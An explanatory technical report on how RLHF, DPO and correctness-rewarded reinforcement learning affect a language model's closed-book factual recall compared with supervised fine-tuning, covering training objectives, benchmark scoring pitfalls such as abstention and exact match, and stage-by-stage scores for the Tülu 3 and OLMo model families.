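# How reinforcement learning from human feedback changes a language model's factual recall compared with supervised fine-tuning alone

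## What are factual recall, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights come to store facts as a by-product of learning to predict text, so a user who asks "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" will usually get the answer "George Eliot".

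*Factual recall* is a language model's ability to answer a factual question from its weights alone. Researchers call facts held in the weights *parametric knowledge*, as opposed to facts that a user puts in the prompt or that the model finds by search. They call a test of parametric knowledge "closed-book". Much work on question answering is not closed-book. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), earlier projects that applied reinforcement learning to question answering gave the model outside text, which tests searching and reading as well as memory.

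A model learns most of its facts in *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training. Developers then train it further to make it a usable assistant. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers word by word. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), it learns to produce answers that get high scores from a second model, which developers have trained on people's judgements of which answer is better. This report covers whether a model that has gone through RLHF recalls more facts, fewer, or the same ones as a model that had SFT alone.

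### One question through the stages of training

Language models are pretrained on a very large body of text, some of which mentions *Middlemarch* in catalogues, reviews and student essays. At every position in the text, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability it gives to the actual next token. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines the loss to be minimised as the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over all tokens. If the text runs "the novel *Middlemarch*, by George", a model that gives "Eliot" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 for that token, and a model that gives it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. A model trained this way continues text, so it may well follow "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" with another quiz question, because quiz questions often come in lists.

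SFT deals with this by supplying pairs of prompts and answers: the question about *Middlemarch*, say, followed by "George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*." The loss has the same form as in pretraining, but now counts only the tokens of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the collection of examples, $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for its example answer, $y_t$ for the answer's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the model, which assigns probabilities to answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the OpenAI recipe that later work followed. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers and fine-tuned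 GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with demonstration answers. Other language models can also write the answers, as they did for many of the roughly 939,000 prompts that Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used for SFT in *Tülu 3*, an openly published training recipe.

RLHF starts from the SFT model and asks people for something easier than writing an answer. The model produces several answers to one question, and a labeller ranks them. One might name George Eliot in four words, another might name Eliot and add a date, and a third might credit Charlotte Brontë in a graceful paragraph. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a single score, so that its scores agree with the rankings. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also adopt. In compact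 form it reads

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r_2 - r_1}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$; $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$ that the two answers receive for prompt $x$; and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Writing $y_w$ for the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ for the other and $\phi$ for the reward model's own weights, fitting means minimising

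$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is now the collection of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for this step, with four to nine answers to each. Their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward model was learning from a fairly noisy source.

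In the last step the model answers fresh prompts (31,000 of them in this case, with no human labels at all), the reward model scores what comes out, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

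The first term is the average score of the model's own answers to the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, the model as it stood after SFT. The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates. The model trains on answers it currently produces, called *on-policy data*, so no one shows it the right author. The objective also has no term for truth, so naming George Eliot raises the score only to the extent that labellers preferred answers that named her.

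*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) reaches for the same goal without the reward model or the fresh sampling. Rafailov and colleagues begin from a known result: the model that maximises the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Turned round, this expresses the score as $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Call the first part $s_\theta(x,y)$: it is positive when the model now finds an answer more probable than it did after SFT. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

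$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the reward model's loss with $s_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$, averaged over the same kind of comparisons. Each update pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, and does so harder where the model has the pair in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it can fall while both answers become less probable. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that some recipes therefore add an SFT-style term to keep the preferred text likely in absolute terms.

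The preferences used in DPO often come from a machine. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the answer with the highest average as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. *Preference training* is a convenient name for both RLHF and DPO, but a finding about one may not hold for the other.

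Another method, *correctness-rewarded reinforcement learning* (papers call it RLVR, for "verifiable rewards"), replaces preferences with a program that compares the model's answer with a known correct one. Tülu 3 gives 10 points for a correct answer and zero otherwise, on mathematics problems and on instructions whose fulfilment a program can test. In the example of the novel, the graceful paragraph about Charlotte Brontë would score zero. The checker also needs to accept other correct forms of the answer, such as "Mary Ann Evans". *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of reward for factual questions and has a language model judge whether an answer means the same as the reference.

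Many such systems use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model answers one question $G$ times, the answers earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each answer receives an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Take 16 answers to the *Middlemarch* question, scored 1 or 0. If eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1 and each wrong one about −1. If only one is right, it gets about +3.9 and the others about −0.26. Nathan Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), traces this extra weight to the division by the standard deviation, and adds that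 removing the division would play down questions with only a few correct answers, which may be valuable ones. If none of the 16 is right, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing in that round.

Developers can use the same algorithm with different rewards. Ouyang and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation, an older relative of GRPO) with a reward model, and Tülu 3 used PPO with a checker. Developers also mix rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes a final round of reinforcement learning that rewards correctness on reasoning problems and adds preference-based rewards for general prompts during the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. Lambert notes that many recipes that reward correctness leave out the KL penalty.

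### How much a training signal can carry

Suppose a model's weights leave a million people equally likely to have written a certain novel. Picking out one takes about 20 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with even odds. An SFT example contains the author's name, so it provides all 20 bits at once. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, as does a right/wrong verdict. If the checker rejects Charlotte Brontë, 999,999 candidates remain. A verdict provides less information when the odds are uneven, averaging about 0.08 bits if the model is right one time in a hundred. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *bits per sample* that, for this reason, reinforcement learning yields far less information per sample than supervised learning through most of training, and that it also requires generating a long answer to get a single reward.

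Reinforcement learning supplies little information in total. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts one bit per sampled answer, so a run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each supplies at most 320,000 bits. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek's model trained purely by reinforcement learning, received 5.3 million. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates very roughly that GPT-4 had 3 bits of capacity for each token of its pretraining text. At that rate, 320,000 bits correspond to about 107,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Human rankings also supply little information. Even if each of Ouyang and colleagues' 33,000 prompts had come with nine strictly ranked answers, the rankings would have held about 610,000 bits.

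Experiments support the small numbers. Thinking Machines trained models on mathematics by rewarding correct answers and adjusting only a small add-on to the weights, with about 3 million parameters for a model of 8 billion. This matched the results of adjusting all the weights. With SFT on large datasets, small add-ons ran out of capacity.

People therefore commonly expect the later stages to add few facts. This is reasonable, but training that adds little information can still change behaviour a lot. Beren Millidge, in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), accepts that reinforcement learning supplies few bits but argues that they all bear on the task, whereas most of what pretraining supplies is irrelevant to it. On this account, which Millidge calls speculative, reinforcement learning works well when the required change to the starting model is only a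 few bits. If the account is right, a reward could turn a name the model already produces now and then into its usual answer, but could do very little for a name it never produces.

The one-bit count is also more accurate for some methods than for others. A DPO label carries one bit, but the loss raises the probability of the whole preferred text, and in Tülu 3 other models wrote much of that text, so the trained model could learn a fact from it. In RLHF, the reward model starts as a language model, and its pretrained knowledge may affect its scores.

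### Encoded, recalled, stated, used

"The model knows who wrote *Middlemarch*" can mean several things, and later training may affect them differently.

A fact is *encoded* if the model can reproduce it in a setting close to the text it learned from. For example, given "*Middlemarch: A Study of Provincial Life*, by George", it continues with "Eliot". The fact is *recalled* if the model also produces it in answer to a question, without documents or search. Recall comes in degrees. Yang and colleagues draw 128 answers to each question and call the number of correct ones *accessibility*. A model that produces "George Eliot" 20 times in 128 and "Jane Austen" 70 times will normally get the question wrong, even though it can produce the right name. They point out that a count of zero does not prove that the fact is absent.

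A model that can recall a fact may still not state it. It may instead decline to answer or say that it does not know, which is called *abstention*. Ouyang and colleagues told their models to reply "I have no comment" when uncertain, and found that the RLHF models leaned more towards true but uninformative replies than the original GPT-3 did. Abstention can change a model's factual score without any change in what it remembers. Suppose a model attempts all 100 questions in a test and gets 40 right. After further training, it declines 50 and gets 38 of the rest right. Its score over the whole test drops from 40% to 38%, while its accuracy on the questions it attempts rises from 40% to 76%. We can't tell from either figure whether it would still give the other two correct answers if pressed.

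From early on, part of the purpose of preference training was to select what a model states. For example, Rafailov and colleagues write that developers want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

Finally, a model that can recall a fact may not be able to *use* it in an inference. To answer "In which county was the author of *Middlemarch* born?", a model must combine who wrote the novel with where she was born (Warwickshire), and it may fail even if it can recall each fact when asked separately. Researchers call this kind of inference *out-of-context inference* when the facts appeared only in the training data and none of them is in the prompt.

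### What "RLHF versus SFT alone" compares

Experiments usually compare a model after SFT with the same model after both SFT and RLHF, rather than a model given only SFT with one given only RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, began reinforcement learning from the SFT model, penalised divergence from it, and used a 175-billion-parameter SFT model as the baseline for their human evaluations. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues released a *checkpoint* (a saved copy of the model) after each of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, so anyone can compare the stages by putting the same factual questions to all three.

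Comparing an SFT model with the same model after RLHF shows how further training changed a real model, but it does not isolate the effect of the preference signal. The later checkpoint has also had more updates, on prompts that may not have been used to train the earlier one. Ouyang and colleagues also trained their InstructGPT models on some pretraining text during RLHF, to repair losses on standard language tests. If InstructGPT recalls a fact that the SFT model misses, the preference signal may not be the reason.

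Yang and colleagues instead copy one finished model and train each copy on the same factual questions with a different method: SFT on reference answers, DPO on pairs, correctness-rewarded reinforcement learning, or *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, which is SFT on the model's own correct answers. They also remove test questions that ask for facts in the training set. Differences between the copies then reflect the training method far more directly than differences between successive checkpoints do.

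This same-questions comparison does not directly test RLHF against SFT alone. The starting models were instruction-tuned releases from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, which had already been through their developers' SFT and preference training, so the copy labelled "SFT" had more than SFT. The reinforcement learning copy was rewarded for correct answers, not for human approval. Reinforcement learning could therefore beat SFT on the same trivia questions even if ordinary RLHF, added to an ordinary SFT model, left recall unchanged or made it worse.

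## How can better recall be told apart from a better answering style?

Researchers compare SFT and RLHF models by their scores on factual tests, which depend on how a model answers as well as on what it can recall. A model that learns to reply in two words, or to decline hard questions, can gain or lose many points with no change in its parametric knowledge.

### The main closed-book tests

TriviaQA and Natural Questions both come with source documents, so they can be used to test reading. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) has 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts, along with documents that contain evidence for the answers. Natural Questions pairs real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. To test recall, researchers ask the questions closed-book, meaning without the documents, as in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language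 Model?* (2020).

Natural Questions mostly concerns well-known people and things. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, which has more questions about obscure subjects. Its 14,000 questions were generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, using templates for 16 relationships such as author, director and country. Each question is labelled with its subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, as a measure of popularity. GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly overall, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Some of the relationships are easy to guess. A person's name often suggests their nationality, and "red" is a good guess for a colour.

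Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, designed SimpleQA as a hard test of 4,326 questions, each with one answer that should not change over time. They kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong and a second person independently gave the same answer as the first. They estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000 questions, partly because it was repetitive, with 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. SimpleQA is better suited to large models than small ones. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Yang and colleagues started from answered only 4–5% of the questions correctly, which leaves little room to see a decline. A newer test, FACTS Parametric, includes only questions whose answers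 Wikipedia supports. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), this makes it likely that the fact was in the model's training data, so a wrong answer is more likely to reflect failed recall.

Long answers need another method. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked models for biographies, split each biography into short statements and checked every statement against Wikipedia. The score is

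$$\text{FActScore} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\text{supported statements in the answer to } x}{\text{all statements in the answer to } x}\;\middle|\;\text{the model answers } x\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $\mathbb{E}_x$ an average over prompts. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same ratio. It measures precision, the share of what a model states that is true. A biography with 8 supported statements out of 10 scores 80%, and one with 18 out of 30 scores 60%, although the second contains more than twice as many true facts. Prompts that the model declines drop out of the average. Min and colleagues also found that statements late in a biography were less accurate than early ones, so a model could raise its score by stopping sooner.

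### Why TruthfulQA is mostly a test of something else

Papers on preference training often report TruthfulQA scores, which readers may take as a measure of knowledge. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* so that some people would answer them wrongly because of a common false belief. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis. They tested many of the questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right.

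The false answer to such questions may be very common in the training text, so a model that has learned the text well will tend to repeat it. The model may also be able to recall the truth, and the test shows which of the two answers it gives.

Lin and colleagues' results on model size support this reading. Larger models generally did worse on questions built around misconceptions. The largest in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Larger models did better on trivia questions with the same sentence structure but no misconception. If the misconception questions tested recall, larger models should have done better on those too.

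TruthfulQA also counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would score 100% for truthfulness. GPT-3 with its best prompt was truthful on 58% of the questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%. Changing the prompt changed the first figure considerably but the second very little. A higher truthfulness score after preference training could therefore come from more caution or from repeating myths less often, and is weak evidence about recall unless the share of answers that are both truthful and informative also rises.

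### What can move a score when recall stays the same

Suppose one model answers the question about *Middlemarch* with "George Eliot" and another with "The novel is by George Eliot, the pen name of Mary Ann Evans." Under *exact match*, which requires the whole answer to equal a reference answer after light tidying, only the first is correct. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) compared exact match with human judgment and found that exact match severely underestimated accuracy, mostly because of differences in wording. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), GPT-4 scored about 62% on Natural Questions by string matching and roughly 80% by human judgment, and the two methods ranked models differently. Training a model to answer in the expected form can therefore look like a gain in knowledge. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning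 Language Models*, a gain on TriviaQA was 27.1 points under exact match but 9.9 points under looser scoring.

PopQA's scoring, by contrast, is too lenient. It accepts an answer if any part of it matches a reference answer, which favours longer answers. A paragraph that mentions Charlotte Brontë, Jane Austen and George Eliot would pass if any one of them were the reference answer. Preference training often changes the length of answers, so it could lower an exact-match score and raise a PopQA score at the same time.

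Using a language model as the judge avoids most problems caused by differences in wording, but the judge needs checking because training might teach a model to produce answers that the judge favors. Yang and colleagues compared their judge's grades with people's on 200 answers. Agreement rose from 89% before reinforcement learning to 95% after it, and the judge never accepted an answer that people rejected. Hedged answers are harder to grade. Haas and colleagues had a judge grade the same replies ten times and found that its grades varied on soft refusals and on replies with extra information. They rewrote its instructions so that a reply listing several candidates counts as an attempt only if it settles on one.

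The prompt also affects how well a model answers. A *few-shot* prompt puts some solved questions before the real one to show the model what an answer should look like. This helps a pretrained model most and may help an SFT or RLHF model very little. *When Not to Trust Language Models* gave 15 solved examples to some model families and none to GPT-3, to save money, so its comparison between families reflects differences in prompting as well as knowledge.

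Reasoning in writing before answering can raise a model's score substantially, even on one-step questions. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 45.2% on TriviaQA with reasoning switched off and 60.1% with it on, using the same weights. A gap of this size could appear between an SFT model that answers at once and a model that later training has taught to reason at length. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by telling every model to answer without reasoning, but a model trained to reason may do unusually badly when it can't.

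Test facts can leak into training data. For *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020), three annotators looked for training questions that paraphrased a test question and had the same answer. They found matches for 32.5% of test questions in Natural Questions and 33.6% in TriviaQA, as reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). A leak in pretraining data helps both an SFT model and the RLHF model trained from it, but a leak in fine-tuning data may help only one of them, in which case the comparison measures exposure to the answers.

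### A worked example of abstention

In an invented example, an SFT model answers all 1,000 questions in a test and gets 400 right. After RLHF, it answers 600 of them and gets 380 right.

| | SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 | 380 |
| Wrong | 600 | 220 |
| Declined | 0 | 400 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 40% | 38% |
| Precision on attempted questions | 40% | 63% |
| F-score | 40% | 47.5% |
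| Average with 1 point off per wrong answer | −0.20 | +0.16 |

Wei and colleagues score SimpleQA with the *F-score*, the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision, which equals $2c/(N+A)$ for $c$ correct answers, $N$ questions and $A$ attempts. They point out that this encourages guessing. Each extra attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, if correct, 2 to the numerator, so a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current score, a threshold of only 24% here. Their alternative gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and $-p$ for a wrong answer, where the evaluator chooses $p$ according to how harmful errors are.

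The RLHF model is slightly less accurate than the SFT model but much better by every other measure. Asking the questions again and requiring a best guess each time would show whether it recalls more or less. If it keeps its 380 correct answers and gets 20 of the 400 declined questions right, it matches the SFT model's total, and RLHF changed only which answers it stated. If it gets 80 right, its recall has improved, and if it gets none right, it recalls 20 fewer answers than the SFT model. The SFT model needs the same retest, because the new instruction may change its answers too.

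Real models differ by even more than this. In Haas and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and GPT-4o attempted 97%. GPT-4o answered more of all the questions correctly (34.4% against 19.2%), but Claude was correct more often on the questions it attempted (54.1% against 35.5%).

### Counting correct answers over many samples

A forced answer still shows only one answer per question. To see whether a model can produce the right one at all, researchers sample many answers and report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are correct, the usual estimate is

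$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose $k$ answers from the $n$, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose $k$ wrong ones. Suppose a model names George Eliot in 8 of 128 samples. Its pass@1 is 8/128, or about 6%. For $k=16$ the fraction is about 0.33, so pass@16 is about 67%. The simpler formula $1-(1-c/n)^k$ would give 64%, which is a little low. Researchers average the estimate over all the questions in a test.

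If training raises pass@1 and leaves pass@128 unchanged, it has probably made answers the model could already produce more likely. But a high pass@k is weaker evidence of knowledge when a question has few plausible answers. A model that picked at random among ten countries would have a pass@16 of 81%. Frequent abstention lowers pass@k at every k, so the instruction to give a best guess is needed here too.

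### WikiProfile: separating stored facts from recalled ones

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that distinguishes facts a model never stored from facts it stored but can't recall. The benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. Thirteen models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families answered every question eight times. A question's grade, $g(q)$, is the share of correct answers among those that a judge could mark as right or wrong.

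Two of the ten questions test encoding. The model sees the Wikipedia text up to the point where the fact appears, typically about 100 words, and must either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. Four questions test knowledge without that text. Two ask for the fact in the direction in which Wikipedia gives it and two in reverse, each in a formal and a natural wording. The other four are multiple-choice versions. With $E_f$ for the encoding questions about a fact $f$ and $Q_f$ for the knowledge questions, the definitions are

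$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q\in E_f,\; g(q)>0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q\in Q_f,\; g(q)>0.5$$

A fact counts as stored, or encoded, if the model succeeds once in a helpful context, but as known only if it succeeds on all four questions. The team tested encoding without reasoning (which they call "thinking") and knowledge both with and without it. Each fact then falls into one of five profiles, shown here with the percentages for three of the models.

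| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |

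GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95–98% of the facts, but the frontier models fail to recall 25–33% of them without thinking. In models trained to think, thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts that are encoded but not directly known. It recovers at most about 20% of the facts that are not encoded, which suggests that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have already encoded.

The same pattern holds for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and directly recalls 63.3% of those it encodes. For the most-visited pages, the figures are 99.5% and 84.6%. So a large model that scores low on PopQA's obscure questions may still have encoded the facts.

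Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four knowledge questions. A model that passed each question on 90% of facts, with its failures scattered at random, would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%, even with no special difficulty in recall. Failures on the same fact are surely more correlated than this, and a gap remains under a milder rule. When only the two direct questions count, GPT-5 still misses about 17% of the facts it encodes.

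WikiProfile compares finished models rather than stages of training. GPT-5 and Gemma 3 differ in size, pretraining text and all later training, so the results can't show whether RLHF made facts easier or harder to recall. They do show that better recall could give the strongest models access to many facts they already store. Running the same test on an SFT checkpoint and the RLHF model trained from it would address this report's question much more directly.

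### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of training methods needs models of the same lineage, the same prompts, matched data, disjoint facts and repeated runs.

Two models have the same lineage if they come from the same pretrained model, and preferably the same SFT checkpoint. If the pretrained models differ, differences in pretraining could easily outweigh any effect of the later stages.

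The models being compared should get the same instructions, solved examples, sampling settings and room for reasoning, and one scorer should mark all the answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open family of models, uses the same settings for its reasoning and ordinary models and removes the reasoning text before scoring. The scorer then can't find an answer in that text, but the model still benefits from having written it. It is safer to report scores with and without reasoning, and with and without abstention.

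Matched data means each method trains on the same questions for a similar number of updates. Training a second copy of the SFT model with more SFT on the RLHF prompts would show how much of a change comes from extra training alone.

Facts are disjoint when no test question asks for a fact in the fine-tuning data, even in different words. Yang and colleagues found overlapping questions by searching for test questions similar in meaning to a training question and having a language model decide whether both concerned the same fact.

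Repeated training runs show how much of a difference is due to chance. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reports that scores from three runs of a small Gemma model with different random seeds had a standard deviation of up to 1.2 points on a single test. The choice of test questions adds more uncertainty. In the invented example, the two models differ by 20 correct answers in 1,000. McNemar's test, a standard check here, uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other doesn't. If there are 100 of these, split 60 to 40, the difference is just significant at the usual 5% level, but if there are 200, split 110 to 90, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

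## Do factual scores rise or fall when preference training follows supervised fine-tuning?

The Allen Institute for AI trained three families of open models (Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3) with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning that mainly rewards correct answers, and published scores after each stage. The table shows these scores, taken from Lambert and colleagues, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and *Olmo 3*. Of the three tests, PopQA comes closest to measuring recall alone. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that requires reasoning as well as factual knowledge, and TruthfulQA mostly tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

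Each cell gives the score after SFT → DPO → reinforcement learning.

| Model | PopQA | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 46.8 → 56.1 → 55.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 48.6 → 46.3 → 46.5 | 78.9 → 83.3 → 83.1 | 55.7 → 67.9 → 67.6 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 55.7 → 55.4 → 55.5 | 84.4 → 86.6 → 87.0 | – |
| OLMo 2 1B | 12.7 → 12.3 → 12.9 | 36.4 → 39.9 → 40.0 | 42.1 → 46.4 → 48.7 |
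| OLMo 2 7B | 23.6 → 23.5 → 23.2 | 61.1 → 60.8 → 61.3 | 48.6 → 56.0 → 56.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.4 → 29.0 → 28.8 | 68.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 | 57.1 → 63.9 → 64.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 35.4 → 36.4 → 37.5 | 76.1 → 78.0 → 77.3 | 61.3 → 73.5 → 73.2 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 20.8 → 24.7 → 23.7 | 74.9 → 74.8 → 77.8 | – |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 33.1 → 37.0 → 31.9 → 30.9 | 85.3 → 85.2 → 85.4 → 86.4 | – |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 16.5 → 20.7 → 14.1 | 67.1 → 69.1 → 69.1 | – |
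| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 23.7 → 28.5 → 25.0 | 79.0 → 81.9 → 80.9 | – |

The "Think" models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the "Instruct" models answer directly. The fourth figure for Olmo 3 Think 32B comes from continuing the reinforcement learning for 2,300 steps instead of 750.

DPO changes PopQA scores by a point or less in six of the seven Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models, while Tülu 3 70B loses 2.3 points. In all four Olmo 3 models, DPO raises scores by 3.9 to 4.8 points, and reinforcement learning then lowers them by 1.0 to 6.6 points. At the end of training, all eleven models are within three points of their SFT scores, four higher and seven lower.

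DPO raised Tülu 3 70B's MMLU score by 4.4 points but lowered its PopQA score by 2.3, so an average over "knowledge" tests would have hidden the loss. These models may reason before they answer an MMLU question, so better reasoning can raise the score even if the model has learned no new facts.

Some of the changes are too small to distinguish from noise. *Olmo 3* reports a standard deviation of about 0.16 points for PopQA, averaged over 14 models that were each evaluated three times. The difference between two single evaluations would have a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. If two checkpoints get different scores on a tenth of PopQA's 14,000 questions, the difference between their overall scores also has a standard error of about 0.27 points from the choice of questions. Changes of 0.1 to 0.4 points are therefore consistent with no change, while the 2.3-point loss and the 4-point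 gains are real differences between those checkpoints. Neither estimate includes the variation between training runs with different random seeds, which could be larger.

### What the stages trained on

No person labelled the preferences behind any of these DPO scores. OLMo 2 follows the Tülu 3 method and uses GPT-4o to judge the answers. For the 7B model, the developers collected about 367,000 prompts and drew answers from a pool of 20 models and from early SFT versions of OLMo 2.

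The developers of the Olmo 3 Think models didn't use a judge either. For each of 200,000 prompts, they had a large model (Qwen3 32B) write the preferred answer and a tiny one (Qwen3 0.6B) write the rejected answer. They call this *delta learning* because the useful signal is meant to lie in the difference between the two answers. The Instruct models used about 260,000 pairs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), these included 125,000 delta-learning pairs and 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model. The rest were longer conversations.

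The last stage, reinforcement learning, also differs between families. OLMo 2 used mathematics problems and instructions that a program could check, with a KL penalty. Olmo 3 dropped the penalty and added code and general chat. Qwen3 32B scored the quality of each chat answer from 0 to 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. Chat made up about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts for the Think models and 29% of those for the Instruct models. Olmo 3's last stage therefore mixes rewards for correctness with rewards based on a machine's preferences, and very little of it trains the model to give short factual answers.

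### Why Olmo 3's PopQA scores rise and then fall

DPO raised Olmo 3 Think 32B's PopQA score from 33.1 after SFT to 37.0, or about 550 more correct answers. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred answers, scores only 30.7. Its answers may still have taught Olmo 3 some new facts, but it seems more likely that DPO mostly changed how often, or in what form, Olmo 3 produced facts it already had.

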